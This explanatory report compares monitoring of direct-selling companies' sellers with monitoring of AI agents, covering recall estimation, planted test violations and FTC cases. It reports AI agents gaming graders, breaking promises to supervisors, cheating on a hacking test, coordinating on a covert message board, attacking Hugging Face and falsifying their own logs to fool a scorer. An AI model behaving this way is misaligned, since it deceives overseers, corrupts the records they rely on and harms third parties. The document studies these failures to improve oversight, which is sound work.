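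The missing record was itself the violation, so the regulator didn't have to prove that anyone had lied to a client in a lost message. That avoids the worst problem with hidden claims, which is that nobody can review them. But it also means that nobody can learn from the case how much misconduct the messages contained. Many of the staff probably used WhatsApp because their clients did.

Direct selling companies can adopt only part of this rule. They can require sellers to register business accounts and groups, but they have no right to copies of all Dana's private conversations. An agent has no private life to protect, so its operator can list the channels it may use and treat any message outside them as a violation, without first deciding whether the message is harmful.

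### Three reasons an agent gets it wrong

Suppose the supplement company's email agent tells a customer "I've refunded you" when it has issued no refund. The cause could be any of these:

- **An error.** The payment software returned an unclear reply and the agent took it as a success.
- **Playing to the grader.** A grader is whatever scores a model's output, in training or in a test. If confident closing messages scored well in training whether or not the work was done, the agent may have learned to write them.
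- **Avoiding notice.** The agent changed the record, or moved the conversation elsewhere, so that nobody would see that the refund was missing.

The customer is $40 short in every case, and one trace may not show whether the agent made an error, played to a grader or tried to avoid notice. The company can learn more by varying the conditions. Errors should be about as common whether or not the agent has any reason to expect a check. An agent that plays to a grader will change its behavior when it gets different information about what the grader rewards. An agent that avoids notice takes extra steps that only serve to hide something.

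Sellers and agents go wrong for much the same reasons. But a seller earns commission for as long as she sells, while an agent's rewards usually came from training that has already ended. Researchers have to test whether those rewards still affect its behaviour.

### Measuring how far a model follows its grader

Ordinary tests can't distinguish a model trying to do what its developer intends from one trying to get a high score, because both act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what the model believes about its grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

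The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented the grader's preference as fact. They didn't put the preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test and tailor its answer to what the testers seem to want. The documents described only what people and graders wanted and never showed a model acting on it, since the model being trained might have copied the example.

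A single belief was not enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and starts using it, it may have concluded that users like it too. So the researchers trained two copies of the model on opposite stories. In one, the grader preferred style A and the developer preferred style B. In the other, they swapped the preferences. The measure is the difference between the copies:

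gap = (rate of A when the grader prefers A and the developer prefers B) − (rate of A when the grader prefers B and the developer prefers A)

A positive gap means the model sides with its grader. Most of the tests used log-odds instead of raw rates, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The preferences concerned harmless matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of those other parties, although a general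 increase in obedience would have raised it too.

A further test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. This table gives the share of runs in which it did:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
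|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make it less honest, but learning that it rewarded honesty made the late version keep its word. This helps an operator only while the agent believes that someone is grading its honesty.

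To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used it on models they had trained to please one party. It mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one style preference, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

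The main evidence comes from one training run of an older model, on short coding tasks, before any safety training. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. The extra documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody measured. The study shows that a training run at a major developer could produce this tendency without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show how a released customer service agent would behave.

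That matters for an operator who wants to train an agent on its own violations. Højmark and colleagues suspect that such training can teach a model what the grader checks without changing the model's aims. The supplement company's agent might learn to avoid the phrases its monitor flags and imply the same cures in new words, much as sellers may have done with "financial freedom". To find out, the company should check the retrained agent with reviewers whose verdicts weren't used in the training.

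### Agents that tried to fool a scorer

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of agents taking steps to hide what they had done. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

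OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and the instructions allowed only one way of solving each task. Some tasks could not be solved that way, which the test's designers had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found traces of other agents in a system they all shared. They turned it into a message board, which about 1,200 agents used. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

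The agents had a working cheat within hours. They did not submit it as it was, because they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. Over the next few days, they put much of their work into making the cheat look legitimate, and the attack grew out of this effort. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 said that one reason was to get information about the scorer or access to it.

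OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed. Believing they were monitored did not stop them from cheating, but it gave them a reason to hide it.

Some of them acted on that reason. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in altering their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contain false entries, where the recorded result of a command is not what the command produced. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious trials. The agents said they were trying to get past the scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the worst exceptions, an agent submitted a malicious software change and described it misleadingly.

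These agents therefore belong in two of the three groups. Like reward-seeking models, they pursued a good score, and they falsified records to get it. The distinction between fooling a scorer and fooling a person helps explain the cause, but it offers an operator little reassurance, because people rely on the same transcripts and a false entry misleads anyone who reads it.

The percentages cover only agents that used the message board, so they are not base rates for agents in general. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and their task in the test was to break into software. Wijk and colleagues examined a single week, within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which could also remove confidential details. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in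 the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. More skilful tampering might also have left no evidence.

### What the two cases have in common

IM Mastery Academy's sellers and the ExploitGym agents both left the channel that others were watching and tried to influence what appeared in the record. In both cases, the idea spread through a group. A single message carried the company's naming rule to 290 people. On the agents' board, over 90% of the agents that had been active for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. Many did so even though they had described the attack in their reasoning as outside their task.

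When a company dismisses a seller who hides her claims, it at least removes someone who knows how to do it, but a restarted agent can rediscover the trick by itself. In June, agents left messages for one another in the shared system. After heavy use by agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, fixed a security hole and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day new agents were exchanging messages again. They could not have learned this from the erased messages, but they were in the same situation as the earlier agents and found a similar solution.

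So the situation has to change as well. Many of the agents had no honest way to pass, and most of iMarketsLive's sellers could not have matched the incomes in its posts by telling the truth about their own. The supplement company can let its agent report "I can't complete this refund" and count that as a correct result, so that the agent has less reason to pretend it succeeded. The company should test this with requests that really are impossible.

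The company should also keep its main record where the agent can't write to it. Some ExploitGym agents edited the logs they could reach, but the investigators later read different logs.

Finally, sellers and agents need to know the rules, but they don't need to know how they are monitored. DSSRC has to publish its list of phrases so that honest sellers can follow it, but it doesn't have to publish its search terms. The supplement company can tell its agent exactly when a refund is allowed without telling it which conversations reviewers will read.

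## Judging whether the monitoring works

A compliance manager will probably report the year's flags and removals, because the software already counts them. Suppose a direct selling company got 400 posts taken down last year. That would be 80% of the prohibited claims if its sellers published 500, but only 5% if they published 8,000, and the manager would report the same 400 removals to the board in either case.

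Changes in the count are just as hard to interpret. Flags go up when sellers make more claims, but also when the company adds a search term or the monitor raises more false alarms. They go down when sellers improve, but also when sellers hide their claims or someone turns off part of the monitor. Herbalife paused some keyword searches in September and October 2025, which could have caused a drop in flags that looked like progress.

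To know whether the monitor works, the company has to estimate how many violations it missed.

### Reading what the monitor passed

Suppose the supplement company's agents produce a million outputs. The monitor flags 5,000, and reviewers confirm that 2,000 of those are violations, so precision is 40%. Nobody has read the other 995,000, so the company has reviewers read 1,000 of them chosen at random, and they find two violations.

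- Rate among unflagged outputs: 2 / 1,000 = 0.2%
- Estimated violations missed: 0.2% × 995,000 = 1,990
- Estimated recall: 2,000 / (2,000 + 1,990) = about 50%

The estimate depends on just two outputs, and another random 1,000 could easily have contained none or five. The 95% interval for two in 1,000 runs from about 0.024% to 0.72%, which means that the monitor missed somewhere between 240 and 7,170 violations. Its recall could be anything from 22% to 89%. Reading more outputs narrows the range, but slowly:

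| Unflagged outputs read | Violations found | Estimated recall | 95% interval | Reading time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 50% | 22% to 89% | 50 hours |
| 10,000 | 20 | 50% | 39% to 62% | 500 hours |

These intervals account only for sampling error and assume that the readers recognise every violation in the sample. If the readers of the first sample noticed only half, the monitor probably missed about 3,980 violations and its recall is nearer 33%. The ASA used specialists to check its sample of unflagged alcohol ads, which reduces this problem but costs more.

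Finding no violations in a sample of unflagged outputs is weaker evidence than it seems. If a share p of the unflagged outputs are violations, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A clean sample of 1,000 is therefore still consistent with a rate near 0.3%, or about 3,000 missed violations and a recall of 40%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the company would have to show that the monitor missed no more than 222 violations, which would require its readers to check about 13,400 unflagged outputs without finding a violation.

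### Sampling some groups more heavily

The company can learn more from the same 50 hours by dividing the unflagged outputs into groups and sampling each one separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Suppose 45,000 of them scored just below the monitor's cut-off:

| Group | Outputs | Read | Violations found | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 45,000 | 500 | 20 | 1,800 |
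| All other unflagged outputs | 950,000 | 500 | 0 | 0, but possibly as many as 5,700 |

The first group alone almost certainly contains at least 1,100 violations, so recall can't be much above 64%, whatever the second group contains. A simple random sample of the same size could not rule out recall of 89%. But the clean result in the second group still leaves room for thousands more violations. A stratified sample can show that a monitor is poor with fairly little reading, but showing that one is good takes far more.

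The company has to scale up each group separately. If it pooled the results, it would get 20 violations in 1,000 outputs, apply that 2% rate to all 995,000 and conclude that the monitor had missed 19,900, about 11 times too many.

It can also group conversations by how much harm a miss would do. If only 300 unflagged conversations mention stopping a medicine, people can read all 300 and count the misses instead of estimating them.

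### Planting violations on purpose

The company can also write violations and slip them into the material the monitor checks. If it plants 100 and the monitor flags 90, recall on the planted cases is 90%, with a 95% interval of 82% to 95%. That interval is much narrower than the one from 50 hours of reading, because the company knows where every planted violation is.

The result holds only for the kinds of violation the testers thought of. A tester who works from DSSRC's phrase list will write "be set for life" but not "handed in my badge on Friday". Reworded versions of violations the monitor missed make better test cases, and customer complaints are a good place to find those violations.

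Planted cases test the reviewers too. The supervisors at Great Point Capital who marked 130 flagged emails as compliant would probably have passed a planted one, and the firm could have discovered the problem within weeks. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted. The company must also leave planted cases out of its violation counts and make sure it doesn't pay out a planted refund.

Planting faults can reveal gaps in a monitor that ordinary traffic does not. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one detail in an agent's first tool call, such as asking for the weather in Manchester instead of London, and let the agent continue. The agents failed 55% of the tasks they had answered correctly without the change. Gurram then replayed 374 runs with such faults through a simple monitor. Its main rule, which stops an agent after a second tool error,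 fired on 3.2% of these runs, compared with 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without the fault. The rule could not detect the fault because a request for Manchester's weather is valid.

Regulators can run a similar test on sellers. In April 2026 Forever Living, a direct selling company, settled a case about its earnings claims. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) allows the agency's staff to pose as consumers when dealing with the company or anyone affiliated with it, without giving notice. Someone posing as a recruit can see what a seller promises in private messages, which a search of public posts would miss.

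### Comparing a monitor with chance

Some monitors stop the agent from answering instead of sending flags to a person. Fewer wrong answers then reach users, but that would also happen if the monitor stopped answers at random. A fair test compares the monitor with stopping the same number of answers at random.

Gurram ran this test on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, using 600 tasks with simulated tools. The monitor stopped the agent after a second tool error, or when the agent's answer contained a number that no tool had returned. It stopped 33.5% of the tasks, and the share of all tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

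Most of that reduction came from answering fewer questions. Stopping 33.5% of tasks at random would leave 55.8% × 66.5% = 37.1% with wrong answers, which accounts for about 19 of the 23 percentage points. Only about 4 points came from choosing the right tasks to stop.

The tool-error rule performed much better than the number rule. It stopped 139 tasks, and the agent without the monitor had got 85% of those wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks. The number rule stopped 62 tasks, and the agent had got only 24% of those wrong. This was worse than chance, partly because the rule flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures. A company that looked only at the combined result would keep the number rule even though it was doing harm.

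Even the 4 points depended on a poor definition of a wrong answer. The scoring software counted an answer as right if it shared some wording with a stored reference, and the references described the task without giving the answer. One was "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so an agent could invent a temperature and pass by naming the city. Gurram replaced this scoring method with a program that works out the correct tool results and checks the agent's calls and figures against them.

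On the 475 tasks that the new program could check, the agent gave 144 correct answers without the monitor and 41 with it. The monitor stopped 186 of these tasks, and the agent got 100 of those wrong when it ran without the monitor. Stopping 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Some of that gap may be ordinary variation, since two identical runs of this model get different labels on about 15% of tasks. Gurram nonetheless withdrew the stronger claims about the monitor in earlier versions of the study, which was first released in April 2026.

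People made the same mistake as the old scoring software. Three annotators labelled 100 traces with close agreement (kappa 0.88), but they disagreed with the new program on 18 of the traces it could check. The tools' results supported the program in 16 of those cases, were unclear in two, and never supported the annotators. The annotators had worked from the same uninformative references. Readers who check the supplement company's unflagged conversations could make this mistake too. If they see "I've refunded you" but not the payment record, they will mark a false statement as harmless, which will raise the monitor's estimated recall.

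Language models weren't a good substitute. When Gurram planted the wrong details, the true error rate rose by 22 percentage points across seven models. A panel of three language models judging the same runs detected a rise of 2.5 points.

Comparing a monitor with chance is most informative when the monitor stops or flags a large share of items. The supplement company's monitor flags only 0.5% of outputs. Flagging 5,000 outputs at random would have caught about 20 violations, and the monitor caught 2,000, so it clearly does far better than chance even though it may miss half of the violations.

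### Using someone else's search to check a seller monitor

A direct selling company can't take a random sample of its sellers' posts because it has no list of the posts. It can instead estimate the total number of prohibited claims by comparing its findings with an independent search, much as ecologists estimate fish populations. Suppose the company found 300 prohibited claims and an outside auditor found 100, of which 40 were already in the company's records. The company had found 40% of the auditor's claims, so its recall is probably about 40%, and the total is about 300 / 0.4 = 750.

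The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both look for the brand name, both will miss the posts that leave it out, and the overlap will make the company's recall look too high. Recall will look too low if the company removes claims as it finds them, because the auditor can then find only what the company missed. Both searches should cover the same posts on the same day, before anyone takes anything down.

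Truth in Advertising's audits could serve as the second search. In June 2021, Truth in Advertising (2021) wrote to the FTC asking it to start a penalty programme for direct selling, and attached a list of more than 660 companies. The group has also sent companies examples of their own sellers' claims, as it did in 2017, and a company that receives them can check how many it already knew about. The number of examples doesn't give a violation rate, because the group looks for bad claims and campaigns against them.

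The 2021 letter also quotes the industry's trade association, which wrote that companies will never entirely prevent improper claims. Truth in Advertising criticises this as pessimism. The trade association is right, but its statement is equally true of a company that misses 1% of improper claims and one that misses 95%.

### Whether monitoring protects the company

In Questions 27 and 28 of their guidance on multi-level marketing, FTC staff conclude that sellers are typically the company's legal agents, and that the company is liable when its agents deceive people. Sellers usually speak with the company's actual or apparent authority, meaning that it has asked them to speak for it or has led the public to think so. The staff cite seven court rulings issued between 1957 and 2014. In one, the company was liable even though it had tried to prevent the deceptive claims, and in another even though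 the claims broke its direct instructions.

In their answer to Question 28, the staff say that there is no "safe harbor", meaning that no training, monitoring or enforcement, however effective, guarantees protection from liability. They still want companies to take such steps and make sure that these are "effective in practice". They suggest that, beyond searching public posts, a company could require approval before any income or product claim, demand transcripts of private online chats that sellers use as advertising, and insist on access to private groups.

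A company therefore can't satisfy FTC staff by pointing to the size of its compliance department. But the staff don't explain how to measure whether a programme is effective. A recall estimate with an interval that reflects its uncertainty would be a reasonable start.

Neora, by contrast, won its case in 2023. The federal court found that Neora's sellers were not its agents and credited the company's compliance programme. FTC staff don't include this ruling among the seven they cite for agent liability.

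The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The staff describe what happens when a seller is an agent, and the court decided on the evidence that these sellers weren't agents. Whether a seller is an agent depends on the facts of each business, especially how much control the company has over its sellers' work. One trial court's findings don't bind other courts, and the staff guidance isn't binding on anyone.

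The ruling also isn't evidence that Neora's monitor had high recall. The court had to decide whether Neora was liable, not what share of the deceptive claims the company caught. Truth in Advertising was still finding deceptive posts a year after it warned Neora.

A company that approves every post has more control over its sellers than one that only reads posts afterwards, so strict monitoring might help a regulator argue that the sellers are agents. The Neora ruling suggests that this risk is modest, since the court praised the compliance programme and found no agency. A company that weakened its monitoring to look less controlling would probably be worse off, because it would have more deceptive claims to answer for.

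A court order may require a company to monitor its sellers whether or not they are its agents, and poor monitoring then violates the order. The Forever Living order requires the company to take "all reasonable steps necessary to monitor" its sellers' compliance and to correct those who break the rules. The company must also investigate complaints promptly and tell the person who complained how it resolved the complaint.

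### Violations the company already knows about

A confirmed flag is also evidence that the company knew about a claim. A regulator can then ask why the claim is still up without first asking whether the company could have found it. The FTC used IM Mastery Academy's own violation records this way.

The FTC can also seek more than $50,000 per violation from companies that knew a practice was unlawful, if it has already ruled in a litigated case against another company that the practice is deceptive. It sends companies formal notices so that they can't claim they didn't know. Amway, one of the oldest and largest direct selling companies, received a notice about endorsements in October 2021, according to Truth in Advertising.

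This gives a company a reason not to look for prohibited claims. Suppose two companies each have 200 of them online. The first finds 100 and resolves 80, while the second finds 10 and resolves them all. The second has a perfect resolution rate and no record of unresolved claims, although the first resolved eight times as many. In FTC staff's view, a company answers for its agents' claims whether or not it knew about them, so the second company gains no legal advantage. But a board that sees only resolution rates would reward the second company's compliance manager over the first's.

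A company can protect itself better by recording what it did about each open case and why the claim is still public, as SeneGence did with its letters to LinkedIn. It should also report how many confirmed violations have stayed public for more than 30 days. Unlike a resolution rate, that number gets worse if staff find claims but ignore them.

After reading its sample, the supplement company knows about two missed violations and has good reason to think that there are nearly 2,000 more, but it can't contact the customers who received those because it doesn't know who they are. It can still work out what went wrong in the two cases, search all its traces for the same fault and correct the cause. If it filed the estimate and did nothing, that decision would be hard to defend later.

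### Legal agents and AI agents

The word "agent" can mislead here, because in law it means a person or company that agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. An AI agent is software, which current law doesn't treat as a person, so it can't agree to anything, pay a fine or appear in court.

A human seller can do all three. In April 2026 the FTC (2026) took action against Wellington, a top seller who had allegedly promised recruits at the cosmetics company Farmasi "no less than six figures". By Farmasi's own figures, fewer than 1% of active participants earned that much in 2023. Wellington agreed to a proposed settlement.

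The supplement company's email agent can't enter into a legal settlement, so a person or a company has to be responsible. An operator would also struggle to use the argument that worked for Neora, because the software isn't an independent business selling the operator's products. The operator might argue instead that the model's developer was at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen the error. Courts have not decided how far such arguments protect an operator. We can therefore learn little from the dispute about whether sellers are agents about who pays when software makes a mistake, even though the software is also called an agent.

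### When the monitor's owner profits from the violation

Amway had detailed written rules. Its *QAS Content Standards* (2024) count the promise of a lifestyle as an earnings claim and require the net impression of every message to be truthful and realistic, and FTC staff would have little reason to object to either rule.

On 17 September 2026 the FTC (2026) announced a case against Amway and two affiliated training organisations, World Wide Group and Leadership Team Development. The FTC alleged that the three organisations told potential recruits they could make $40,000 or more. The three will pay $225 million to settle with the FTC and Washington state, the largest settlement in any FTC action against a multi-level marketing company, according to Claims Journal's *Amway, Affiliates Paying $225M to Settle US Claims They Deceived Recruits* (2026).

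Truth in Advertising's *FTC Takes Decisive Action Against Amway* (2026) gives the figures from the complaint. The median bonus in 2023 was $139 before expenses. Fewer than 1,600 of more than 241,000 sellers received $40,000 or more. In recent years, Amway's own sellers bought over three-quarters of the Amway products sold in the United States.

If that last figure is right, Amway made money from recruits who believed the promise, even if they never sold anything, because they bought products themselves. That gave the company a conflict of interest, since it was also responsible for stopping the promise. Better detection doesn't remove the conflict, because the same company decides how much to spend on monitoring and what to do about the results. Amway may also have known about the underlying problem. The complaint quotes a 2019 slide by a senior Amway executive, who wrote that new sellers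 find selling to customers "not rewarded, not taught by leaders and difficult".

In the settlement, Amway agreed to change its practices so that members have less incentive to buy products themselves and recruit others to do the same. Claims Journal mentions no duty to monitor sellers, although a short news report wouldn't list every term of an order. The settlement is therefore better evidence about incentives than about monitoring.

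The conflict can be more direct when the company trains the sellers. The FTC alleged that a Forever Living training video told sellers to show pictures of cars they may have received through the company's incentive programme. If so, a monitor enforcing the ban on lifestyle claims would have flagged sellers for following their training. Forever Living neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but announced that it would stop recruiting US consumers into the business. Its stated reasons included "ongoing compliance, monitoring, and structural obligations", according to Truth in Advertising's *MLMs Continue to Recruit with Deceptive Earnings Claims*.

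An outside auditor helps only with what it is asked to check. Herbalife's 2016 settlement with the FTC required the company to pay for an Independent Compliance Auditor, according to Nutraceuticals World's *Herbalife Reaches Settlement with FTC for $200 Million* (2016). The auditor was to check that Herbalife restructured how it paid its sellers. But the FTC's complaint also alleged false or misleading income claims, according to the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2016), and an auditor who examines a pay plan won't necessarily read sellers' social media posts.

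Agent operators have the same conflict on a smaller scale. The supplement company keeps money when its email agent wrongly refuses a refund, and it sells more turmeric when the agent claims that turmeric cures arthritis. Even without a monitor, managers will notice errors that cost the company money, but they may be slower to improve the detection of errors that earn it money. To test for this, the company could plant 100 wrongly granted refunds and 100 wrongly refused ones and compare how many of each the monitor catches. If it catches 90 of the wrongly granted refunds and 50 of the wrongly refused ones, the difference is too large to be luck.

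### Outside checks on AI developers

AI developers also profit from the systems they monitor, and outsiders can't read their traces without permission.

In October 2026, METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, published such a check on Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims it did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

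METR distinguishes two reasons an agent may do little harm. The monitor may be catching its violations, or the agent may not yet be able to do much. Only the first is evidence about the monitor. If the supplement company has had no serious incidents while its agent could only answer questions, that record is almost no evidence of how well the monitor will work once the agent can issue refunds.

The review also shows how much a reviewer's judgment depends on access. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR these examples, since a company that wanted only a good review could have kept them back.

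On 16 November 2026, California sued another developer, OpenAI, over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegation. It concerns what OpenAI itself did or failed to do, so it doesn't seem to require treating the software as OpenAI's legal agent.

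Whether harm was foreseeable usually depends on what a company knew or should have known. A court might ask what OpenAI's investigation of the 4 July outage should have revealed. OpenAI could reply that an outage is very different from an attack on another company. Both sides' arguments would depend on records that OpenAI holds, much as the FTC's case against IM Mastery Academy depended on that company's internal messages.

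An operator can bring in an outside reviewer without waiting for a lawsuit. The supplement company could hire one and let that person choose the random sample, write the planted cases and read the payment records along with the conversations. The contract should allow the reviewer to publish the recall estimate even if it is low, but not customers' names or illnesses.
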